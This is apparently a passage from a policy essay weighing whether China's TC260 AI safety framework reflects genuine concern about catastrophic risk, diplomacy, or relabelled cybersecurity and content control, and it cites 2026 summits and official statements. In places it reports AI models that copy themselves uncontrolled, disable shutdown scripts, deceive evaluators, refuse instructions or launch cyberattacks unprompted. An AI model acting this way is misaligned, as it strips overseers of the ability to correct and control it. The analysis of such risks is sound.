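TC260 took its examples of misbehaving models from industry reports, but Chinese researchers have produced similar findings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* summarises a 2025 experiment at Shanghai AI Lab on whether AI agents copy themselves spontaneously. The researchers put models in two situations where copying might seem useful: a sudden spike in workload and a decline in the agent's operating resources. They looked at whether a model recognised the need to act, formed an intention to replicate, made the copy and checked that it had achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs TC260's AI safety working group, so the committee almost certainly knows about this work.

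In July 2024, before version 1.0 was released, the state news agency Xinhua published an article on the risk of AI agents deceiving people, subverting safety measures and escaping human control. The article cited a paper in *Science* whose authors included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award. More recently, Chinese experts have drawn on the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by scientists from many countries, and on Mythos, an Anthropic model whose cyberattack abilities alarmed Washington in spring 2026. One analysis, which Concordia AI summarised in May 2026, used both and warned that loss of control could cause security problems in fields from nuclear weapons to finance.

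None of this proves that officials are worried, since reading the literature takes little effort. But it does make it hard to argue that the drafters borrowed the vocabulary without understanding it. That understanding may not carry over into testing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the state think tank CAICT compared Chinese and foreign safety tests in November 2025 and found that they use overlapping methods to test for different things. Foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers concentrate more on whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values.

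The passages on weapons are harder to read as expressions of real concern. Sheehan told the ChinaTalk podcast that people in China have long been more sceptical than Americans about terrorists using AI to make such weapons. He suggested, in what he called a half-baked explanation, that China does not feel besieged by foreign terrorist groups in the way the United States does. Julian Gewirtz, formerly senior director for China at the US National Security Council, disagreed on the same podcast, saying he could think of no regime that plans for the worst as much as Xi Jinping's. He attributed the relative lack of concern to assumptions about how AI differs from existing capabilities, and thought those assumptions might be changing.

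Both of them accept that the concern is relatively weak. If they are right, the passages that most resemble a Western safety policy may be the ones that reflect the least Chinese concern. CAICT left chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its November 2025 report, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. Three days later, the central government published a white paper on arms control with a warning about AI and dual-use chemicals, but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention dangers from AI. Concordia AI suggests that the government may have singled out chemicals to highlight a workshop it had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

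Some Chinese scholars do worry about AI's biological risks. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has argued that models with their safety training removed make dangerous biological materials easier to obtain and reconstruct. TC260 describes much the same mechanism, but Xiao's essay appeared in an academic journal, and it is hard to know how many officials share the view.

### The experts and their influence

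Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, made the strongest statement in support of this view. In a commentary that Sheehan and Singer quote, he wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks "into policy considerations", and gave AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour as examples. Hong also praised the Framework for aligning China with international practice. According to Jiang, his main example of that alignment was the labelling of AI-generated content, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

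Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab made a similar case on the CAC's website. Wang saw a "major leap" from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, and thought TC260 had moved beyond familiar topics such as harmful content to include humanity's long-term survival. The CAC's decision to publish this is some evidence that the concern is real. But Wang listed national security and social stability before human survival among the things to protect.

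A state television interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, republished by the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, offers less support for the view that the concern is real. Asked what set version 3.0 apart from its predecessors, Wen talked about AI agents, whose actions can now extend from computer networks into the physical world, and did not mention human survival. Wen's description of the document as a yardstick for regulators does support this view indirectly, because officials who used it would assess companies against all of it, including the passages on deception and loss of control. But Wen also wanted a "dynamic balance", in which safety measures become stricter or looser as the risk changes, and did not say who would judge the risk.

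Expert opinion matters because Xi does not dictate all Chinese policy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that a "world of ideas", Sheehan's phrase, helps to inspire, frame and shape policy. A scientist on a drafting committee who is worried about AI risk may therefore have some influence on what the state does later, even if the minister has never thought about the subject.

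The most direct evidence comes from people involved in version 2.0. When Sheehan asked some of them what the new safety passages reflected about the policy process, they said that safety was on the agenda and they were thinking about it, but that they did not yet know what they thought. Their account is anonymous and second-hand, but believable, since anyone trying to impress an American analyst would have claimed more. Sheehan's own summary in May 2026 was that safety had risen much higher on the agenda but the government had not made up its mind. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, published the following month, contains a similar judgement that China has grown more attentive to AI risk because frontier AI has developed so quickly.

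Chinese officials' reaction to Mythos could have settled whether the concern is real, but Sheehan heard conflicting accounts of it. Some of his contacts said officials were playing Mythos down as a cyber problem of a kind they had handled for years. Others said officials were shaken and wanted to talk. Both accounts might be true, of different parts of the bureaucracy.

Many Chinese experts are less worried than Hong or Wang. In its November 2025 report, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control "medium-low" priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked slightly higher. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, so it may have grown more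 worried since the report. But according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, people in the Chinese industry were still occupied mainly with practical matters that spring, such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright.

### What party leaders say at home

Chinese leaders have said a lot about AI risk, but usually to foreign audiences. Nearly all of the dozen or so entries in MIRI's memo come from the United Nations, Davos, international conferences or similar settings. These statements are reasonable evidence that China wants other governments to see it as willing to coordinate, but what party officials tell one another is better evidence of what they believe.

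In July 2024, before the Framework was released, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, one of its most important meetings, proposed oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited the official study materials. According to Ng, these materials class AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. The editors emphasised prevention and referred positively to the European Union's AI legislation, the international safety summits and some American standards.

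Ng considers this one of the strongest public signals that people at the top of the system are concerned. Study materials exist to explain the party's decisions to its own officials, so they are unlikely to have been written to impress foreigners. They give less evidence of which dangers the leaders had in mind. The term *anquan* is broad enough that a leader could endorse forward-looking prevention while thinking mainly of disinformation.

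Xi was more specific at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He called for better measures to prevent loss of control and keep AI "always under human control": laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Principle 1.5 of version 3.0, which TC260 published two months later, has the same items in the same order. No Chinese drafter would lightly leave out the leader's list, so the principle is better evidence of Xi's priorities than of TC260's. The agreement between the Framework and the leadership is also less impressive, because TC260 was partly repeating Xi.

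Xi's instructions do not always lead to work on catastrophic risk. In April 2025 he called for emergency management of AI, and TC260 issued guidelines for it that September, a week after version 2.0. Concordia AI reported that the committee sorted incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, with four grades of severity. The guidelines briefly mentioned AI-driven cyberattacks but not loss of control, which the committee had just discussed in the Framework. Concordia AI hopes that the guidelines' reporting channels and response teams will be useful in worse emergencies. They might be, but the committee missed an obvious chance to act on its own warning.

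Party newspapers have also given space to scientists who worry about AI. In January 2026 People's Daily printed a dialogue on superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Zeng has signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. The newspaper's editors may not agree with him, but they presumably knew his views when they invited him.

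### The *Qiushi* essay

The most striking statement came after version 3.0, on 16 November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the essay. In Western writing, an intelligence explosion means recursive self-improvement so fast that people can no longer keep up. This is close to the remark in the preface of version 3.0 that AI already tends to accelerate its own development. Some Chinese readers take the term, 智能爆发, more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence, in which case the journal would be claiming much less.

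Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Officials read *Qiushi* for the party's thinking on doctrine, and a warning there reaches people who would never read a TC260 document.

jacquesthibs also reports the sceptical reply that the essay may represent only the journal's own view. *Qiushi* prints speeches by Xi, but also essays by scholars and officials, which do not have the same authority. The essay also does not call for a slowdown. Its date is another reason for caution, because Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days later, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

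Even on the sceptical view, the editors of the party's theory journal now consider human extinction from AI a respectable subject, which would have been much less obvious in 2024. The essay appeared two months after version 3.0 and so cannot have influenced it, but both may have come out of the same discussions.

### Worry without a slowdown

On 14 September 2026, TC260 released version 3.0, which warned that AI had begun to accelerate itself. The same day, another part of the Chinese state, the foreign ministry, rebuked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) connects the rebuke to an essay in which Amodei had described the grave risks of AI, but also a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Amodei had also proposed a coordinated slowdown, which the ministry dismissed as "fearmongering", as Lee recounts.

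People who think the concern is real can reasonably answer that a Chinese official can fear both losing control of AI and losing to the United States. Amodei's talk of a race made it easy to hear his proposal as a demand that China stay behind. Li Yan, who directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, expressed both fears in a 2025 interview, warning of losing control over advanced, self-learning systems and accusing Washington of treating China's rise as a "tech war".

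This answer makes it harder to test whether the concern is real. If real worry is compatible with refusing to slow down, and with emergency guidelines that leave out loss of control, little that China does could count as evidence against it. Some Chinese experts have helped by describing what a worried state would do. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the central government to have explicit authority, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or deployment of AI systems that pose existential risks. In a separate article in *Science*, Zhou and other legal experts, with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek, suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because open-source ones could be misused. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

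A report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025 included similar ideas at the international level. Zeng Yi co-led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and about forty Chinese and foreign experts contributed. They proposed emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment once a catastrophic risk is identified. The CAC organises the conference, so its officials could have taken up the proposal, but the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts were driving the discussion of frontier risks there and that the top political leadership was not yet doing so. Xi himself spoke about loss of control eight months after the conference.

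## The case that the Framework is mainly diplomacy

China loses very little by warning about catastrophic AI and could gain a good deal. The warnings help its diplomats argue that China should have a say in the world's rules for AI, and they make it harder for American officials to portray the country as a reckless competitor. The Framework is voluntary, so no Chinese company has to give anything up. On this view, TC260 wrote more about loss of control each year because foreign governments were talking more about it, and it might have written much the same even if nobody on the committee had been worried.

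This would also explain why TC260 wrote about terrorists and AI-assisted weapons in version 1.0, and at greater length in 2.0, even though Sheehan and Gewirtz both thought Chinese officials worried relatively little about them. If TC260 had foreign readers in mind, it might well have emphasized a danger that mattered more to them than to officials at home.

### Diplomatic passages in the text

TC260 itself gave a diplomatic reason for the project. As Sheehan and Singer point out, TC260 wrote in version 2.0 that it had created version 1.0 to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments. Xi announced the Initiative, a short statement of China's position on international AI rules, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI and for developing countries to have a greater say.

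The Initiative also calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, as does principle 1.5 of version 3.0. This demand was Chinese foreign policy almost a year before the Framework existed, so its inclusion is poor evidence that TC260 has become more worried. But the Initiative has nothing like version 3.0's account of models that disable shutdown scripts, so TC260 must have had some other reason for including that.

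The CAC began its notice on version 2.0 with the Initiative too. In Geopolitechs's translation, an official from CNCERT-CC said the new version would advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms and help the world share in the technology's benefits. Version 1.0 had called in general terms for openness and shared best practices, but in version 2.0 TC260 named the United Nations, APEC, the G20 and BRICS as places for cooperation.

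The official English versions are weaker evidence of a diplomatic purpose. A committee writing only for Chinese companies would not need them, but translation takes little effort, and foreign companies in China need to follow its regulators' work.

Two passages in version 3.0 look more clearly diplomatic. TC260 promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China launched in July 2026, and complains about foreign export controls on chips and software. A developer can look for other suppliers but cannot change American trade policy. Version 1.0 contained a similar complaint, and the Initiative also objects to barriers that disrupt the AI supply chain. The two passages show that TC260 is willing to put foreign policy into a technical document, but neither is about catastrophic risk, and TC260 could have had other reasons for the passages on weapons and loss of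 control.

### Who the Framework is for

Sheehan and Singer argue that if TC260 writes mainly for foreigners, the Framework is first of all a piece of AI diplomacy. If it writes mainly for people in China, they think the Framework is much more likely to reflect what Chinese experts really think about the risks.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, partly because TC260 released it at Cybersecurity Week, a "thoroughly domestic event", the week before the UN General Assembly met. At the UN meetings, China instead introduced an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative", which they describe as a relatively vague call for other countries to copy China's way of spreading AI through the economy. They also point out that the Framework has led to Chinese technical standards within months.

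China's choice at the UN is good evidence against this view, because its diplomats had an ideal occasion there to present the Framework if they thought it was their best material. The release of version 3.0 ten days before Xi met Trump at the White House is weaker evidence for the view. The drafters may have had the summit in mind, but TC260 publishes in the same week every year, so the date would have been about the same without it.

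The record on standards makes it hard to argue that the whole Framework is for show. A narrower version of the diplomacy reading is still possible, in which the material on labelling and data is for Chinese companies and the material on catastrophe is for foreigners. The early standards don't refute this version, because they dealt with current harms. Writing for a domestic audience doesn't prove real concern either, because a regulator relabelling its old cybersecurity rules would do the same.

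The Framework could easily serve both domestic and foreign audiences. Sheehan and Singer describe it as a way for China to lead by example, without preparing for any specific international agreement. A foreign ministry considering the "Chinese approach" would presumably want to know whether Chinese regulators and companies used it, so China's diplomatic aims give it some reason to make the Framework work at home.

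Diplomats tend to like wording that many governments can accept, while engineers need detail. The undertaking in version 3.0 to "actively study" norms on catastrophic risk seems to be for diplomats, since a company cannot implement it. The box on models that evade shutdown seems to be for engineers, although it might impress a well-informed foreign official more than the undertaking would.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

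China also has institutions whose main job is to deal with foreigners. One is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. It presents itself as China's version of an AI safety institute, the kind of government-backed body that Britain and the United States had set up after Bletchley. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to study the association.

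The British and American institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. CnAISDA did not appear to do such testing. Its main function was to represent China in international discussions, including those with other institutes. Singer and colleagues found this notable because China usually prefers to work through the United Nations.

CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. This structure spared the government from choosing one of them as the national leader. Tsinghua is clearly the central member, and the association's telephone number and address are both there. Some members test models, in a few cases for catastrophic risks such as advice on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. The most surprising member is an industrial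 development centre under the industry ministry, which has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it might provide administrative support, or represent economic development interests in a group otherwise concerned with safety.

The association's Chinese name puts development before safety, and its English name reverses the order. The difference is small, but one would expect it from an organisation that knows what foreign safety researchers want to hear.

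The association's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. Singer and colleagues think the experts involved appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, and trace the association's origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who were already worried in the late 2010s. They think the government probably supports it more to take part in global discussions than out of the same concern. The founders and the government may therefore have had quite different motives for creating it.

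Something similar could be true of the Framework. The Chinese state was willing to support an organisation devoted to catastrophic risk without giving it any power over Chinese developers, which is some of the better evidence for the diplomacy reading. But the comparison is limited, because the Framework belongs to the CAC, which has plenty of power over Chinese developers. China also has less need to use a standards committee to talk to foreign safety experts when it already has an association for that.

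### The World AI Cooperation Organization

When version 2.0 came out in September 2025, Geopolitechs predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. It expected the CAC to concentrate on domestic rules while the new organisation represented China and its allies abroad, including at the United Nations. If so, the Framework is part of the domestic work, which is evidence against reading it as mainly diplomacy. However, TC260 promotes the organisation in version 3.0, which blurs the division somewhat.

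*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the organisation launched with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China pitched it to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. The prediction therefore looks only half right. The organisation may well become China's most prominent international project on AI, but it is badly placed to discuss model testing with British or American specialists, which is what CnAISDA's founders intended CnAISDA to do. Both bodies could continue to operate.

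One of its founding members, Pakistan, warned at the UN Security Council in September 2026 against safety measures that end up denying countries access to technology. Roytburg took this as a thinly veiled criticism of American chip controls, or of regulation that would favour a few top models over open-source ones. TC260 goes further and classes the export controls themselves as a safety risk. Governments that depend on imported technology have good reason to like that definition of safety, so this part of the Framework probably helps China diplomatically.

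### The May summit

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The first meeting was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Trump's trip was the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI. In CFR's *What Trump and Xi Didn’t Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns*, Burns, a former American ambassador to China, linked the decision to Mythos and the fear that criminals or terrorists would use such a model. He compared the planned talks to those that the United States and the Soviet Union began after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

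MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the United States and China had agreed to set up shared guardrails for advanced models, but that sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in China were still uncertain. Trump confirmed that both subjects had been on the agenda, and The Next Web judged his remarks more a procedural signal than a substantive announcement on AI policy. The Cipher Brief called the planned talks the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, although American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks.

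China's agreement to talk fits both readings. A government worried by Mythos would want such talks, and so would one seeking prestige or chips. Chips were on the same agenda, which slightly favors the diplomacy reading, since safety was a friendly subject to discuss alongside a difficult one.

### The answer to Amodei

In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety research can catch up. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and said that pacing development worldwide would require cooperation with China. But he also saw "grave danger" for America and everyone else if China took the lead in AI, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*.

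To prevent that lead, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In effect, he was asking China to join a slowdown on terms designed to keep it behind.

The essay also came at a bad moment, a few days after American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to Associated Press' *China rejects Anthropic CEO’s call to curb its AI development* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" the next day, but also said all parties should work together on AI.

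We can learn almost nothing from the rejection about whether Chinese officials are worried, because a worried government could have refused these terms, just as an indifferent one certainly would have. An offer in which both countries slowed down and the United States relaxed its chip controls would be a better test, but even a Chinese acceptance would be hard to interpret. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, one of the experts interviewed in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. A follower gains time to catch up when the leader slows down, so China might accept the offer regardless of what it thought about the risks.

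Guo's choice of words is a little more informative. A government that mainly wanted to look responsible could have welcomed Amodei's concern about AI and rejected only his proposals on chips. Instead, Guo's ministry talked of fearmongering on the day version 3.0 came out. This counts slightly against the diplomacy reading, at least the version in which the whole Chinese state coordinates its message, but it gives little support to the concern reading either.

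Chinese leaders may take the risk seriously without sharing Amodei's sense of urgency. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans tend to fit every AI incident into a story about how close the world is to human-level AI, while China's political leaders look at new evidence without that story in mind. An official who thought like this could sincerely support more research on loss of control and still find Amodei's timetable absurd.

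Suspicion of Amodei's motives extended beyond Beijing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese officials and state media thought Amodei was trying to give the advantage to the United States.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

Expectations for the next summit were low. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published the day before the leaders met, said that recent talks between the two countries had produced little except frustration. It argued that the countries could at least build channels they would need later.

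On 24 September China's commerce ministry said that the first dialogue on AI had taken place, after Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York earlier in the week. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Both men were also leading their countries' trade negotiations, and looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week, so the setting fits the view that the Framework is mainly diplomacy quite well. But because the incident channel was an American proposal, China's acceptance of it is weaker evidence of Chinese priorities than a Chinese proposal would have been.

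That morning Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg notes that Xi's remark closely echoed speeches at the Security Council the day before, and that it let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Xi had already used the phrase in Shanghai in July, so he did not need to borrow it. The contrast with Trump was useful to China whether or not Xi was sincere.

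The two governments then published almost identical accounts of their agreement, which ChinaTechNews.com quotes. Both announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and China's State Council called the "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said the next exchange would be by November, and the State Council said in November. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI, so the American text makes the agreement sound more focused on superhuman systems than it was. China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but the State Council kept "AI".

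Xi told Trump that the dialogue should help both countries guard against "misuse or malicious use" of AI. That phrase covers use by terrorists and criminals but leaves out systems that escape control on their own, a risk TC260 had just discussed at some length.

The agreement fits both readings for now, because neither government gives anything up until it uses the channel. How they use it could help show which reading is right. The German Marshall Fund lists Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, among several that had recently acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations. If Beijing promptly told Washington about such an incident, it would accept some embarrassment that a government interested only in its image would prefer to avoid.

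### "Joint guardrails" in Shenzhen

The third meeting took place on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the United States had announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and *Qiushi* had published its essay on human survival. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". The next day he called them "joint guardrails".

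Trump also still opposed strong regulation, which he said he would not allow. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's renewed call for human control. As in Washington, Xi could look like the more cautious leader without promising anything definite.

Bessent made the most specific claim, which was that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An understanding about all military decisions that use AI would go much further, but it would also be far harder to verify. It also has little to do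 with the Framework, since TC260 writes for civilian developers and users.

China's record of the meeting is short and adds few details, according to jacquesthibs. This fits poorly with the diplomacy reading. If China mainly wanted credit for responsible behaviour, an agreement with the American president on AI guardrails was excellent publicity, yet China left most of the announcing to the Americans. Perhaps there was not much to announce, or Chinese officials did not want to endorse Trump's version of the conversation.

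If China had been offering to cooperate on safety mainly in return for chips, the new chip restrictions gave it an obvious reason to withdraw the offer that week. It seems not to have done so, which slightly favours the concern reading. But the two leaders were also discussing tariff cuts and an extension of their trade truce, and Xi may have thought that refusing to talk about AI would put those at risk.

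Little has become public since. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue's November session, which both governments had announced, took place.

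## The case that the Framework repackages cybersecurity and content control

Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control, but he did not say which humans should control it. Five days later, Lee, who directs global partnerships at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), asked "whose control?" In Lee's view, Americans argue mainly about safety versus speed, meaning how fast models should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure them, while the main argument in China is about control versus speed. Chinese officials want AI to spread quickly through the economy, but they worry that it will weaken the Communist Party's command of information, data and social order.

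If Lee is right, the Framework's passages on human control may have less to do with AI escaping that control than foreign readers assume. The CAC already polices online content and data, and TC260 could be describing that work in the language of AI safety. Lee does not go this far and accepts that the Framework recognises loss of control and biological risks. But Lee argues that the Chinese experts most worried about these risks have far less institutional power than the security and industrial agencies.

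The SCSP exists to strengthen American competitiveness in AI and other technologies, so it has some reason to stress that Beijing has no plans to slow down, because a cautious China would weaken the case for racing it. Still, most of Lee's facts are easy to check, and analysts with other interests accept several of them. Sheehan and Singer, who would like more dialogue with China, also connect the two kinds of control. They list among the party's fears the risk that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control", but they treat this fear as real and do not suggest that it is a relabelled one.

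### The regulator's older work

The CAC oversees rules on online content, security assessments, the labelling of synthetic media, and the system through which companies register their algorithms. Lee places it on the "control" side of the Chinese bureaucracy, with the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. The state planning agency and the industry ministry are on the "speed" side, and are carrying out a national plan for AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The two sides overlap, since the industry ministry also signed the labelling rules.

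The CAC has a good reason to describe AI risk in terms of networks, data and content. It already regulates these subjects, so this description keeps AI within its remit. This description also suits TC260, a cybersecurity committee that releases the Framework at Cybersecurity Week.

The people who presented version 3.0 to the public did little to discourage this reading. In the broadcast carried by 央广网, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre asked for stronger rules where AI overlaps with data security and personal information protection. Tang Ning, of an alliance of cybersecurity companies, proposed collecting case studies and passing incident notices to security vendors and their customers, and the broadcast quoted nobody on loss of control.

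Even the official explanation of Xi's phrase "always under human control" relies on older law. Two days after Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xinhua, the state news agency, published a commentary, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), with a section on the phrase. As evidence of China's progress, it cited the revised Cybersecurity Law, the rules on synthetic media and generative AI, and standards on AI ethics. The commentary did warn that AI could run out of control and harm human welfare, but it gave the most detail on biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of data. Principle 1.5 of version 3.0 closely repeats Xi's words, so a Chinese company could reasonably conclude that it was already doing most of what the principle requires.

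### Counting the risks

The list of risks in TC260's third version also looks familiar to a cybersecurity specialist. The first 28 items cover all the inherent risks and the first three groups of application risks:

| Heading in version 3.0 | Items | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 | Hallucination, unreliable safety mechanisms, injection attacks, behaviour that departs from expectations |
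| Algorithms | 3 | Opaque reasoning, bias, poor performance in changing or hostile conditions |
| Data | 7 | Unsuitable content, unclear sources, bad labelling, poisoning, improper handling, false personal information, flawed synthetic data |
| Computing facilities and operating environment | 3 | Computing infrastructure, software components, supply chains |
| AI agents | 4 | Identity and permissions, planning, tools, memory |
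| Embodied AI | 4 | Perception, physical action, contact with people, groups of machines |
| Threats to cybersecurity | 3 | The spread of attack skills, outdated defences, attacks that agents start themselves |

Thirteen of the 28 items come under the headings for data, computing and cybersecurity. Four more are recognisably security problems, though TC260 lists them elsewhere: injection attacks on models, and the theft or abuse of an agent's credentials, tools and memory. Content control appears within other items. TC260 lists illegal output as a possible result of both injection attacks and unsuitable training data.

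By contrast, only two of the 28 clearly concern a system acting of its own accord against its operators' wishes. One covers models that deceive evaluators or refuse instructions, and the other agents that begin cyberattacks unprompted.

These proportions are only a rough guide. Some of the data items, such as bad labelling, concern a model's quality more than its security. The count also leaves out later application risks and the derivative risks at the end of the list, where TC260 again includes the possibility that AI will escape human control. A drafter can also split one familiar subject into seven items without thinking it seven times as important as a subject with one item.

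The space given to a topic may be a better sign of emphasis than the number of items on it. TC260 added explanatory boxes to two of these 28 items, those on deceptive models and on agents that start attacks. If the committee had included these two only for appearance, it could have left them as single paragraphs like the other 26.

### What the binding rules cover

The case for repackaging is stronger for what Chinese companies must do by law. Sheehan and Singer write that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and that privacy, discrimination and jobs have been secondary concerns. They expect this to continue.

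Zou, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, describes the main rules in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (2026). The government first issued separate regulations on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, and on generative AI services. Later measures require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones that help investigators trace it. These measures had been in force for just over a year when version 3.0 appeared.

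The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version of the statute to include a provision on AI. The provision commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The revision also raised penalties. A network operator whose neglect of its security duties has especially serious consequences can be fined up to 10 million yuan, and the individuals directly responsible can be fined up to 1 million. But Concordia AI considers the AI provision mostly a signal, and found that it created no new binding duties for AI developers and did not address specific dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

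A company therefore has more to fear from a chatbot that discusses a prohibited subject than from one whose score on a biology test suggests dangerous capabilities. Lee similarly argues that the most immediate constraint on Chinese developers is usually the risk of breaking existing rules, especially on politically sensitive content, and that companies struggle to prioritize distant catastrophes when their political and commercial survival is already at stake.

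But not all of these content rules are political, and some of what foreign analysts call content control would be ordinary regulation in the EU or California. China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Under the guidance, as Zou summarises it, anyone who makes and uses a recognisable digital likeness of a person without consent violates that person's rights, and a generative AI provider is liable if it fails to act promptly after a victim reports defamatory or invasive output. Zou compares the Chinese rules to the EU's transparency duties for AI, which took effect in August, and to laws on political deepfakes in more than 30 American states.

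The legal record also reflects what officials have found urgent and manageable more than the full range of their concerns. Chatbots produced embarrassing text long before they could break into computers, and the CAC already had rules and inspectors for such text. Newer standards and draft laws could change this emphasis on content.

### The state security minister's essay

Lee's main evidence comes from an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in the CAC's own magazine. It appeared on 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0. An abridged text, 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), has Chen's six categories of AI risk in this order:

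1. Political security. Hostile forces can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply, inflame divisions and wage "cognitive warfare" against China, where more than 500 million people use AI products.
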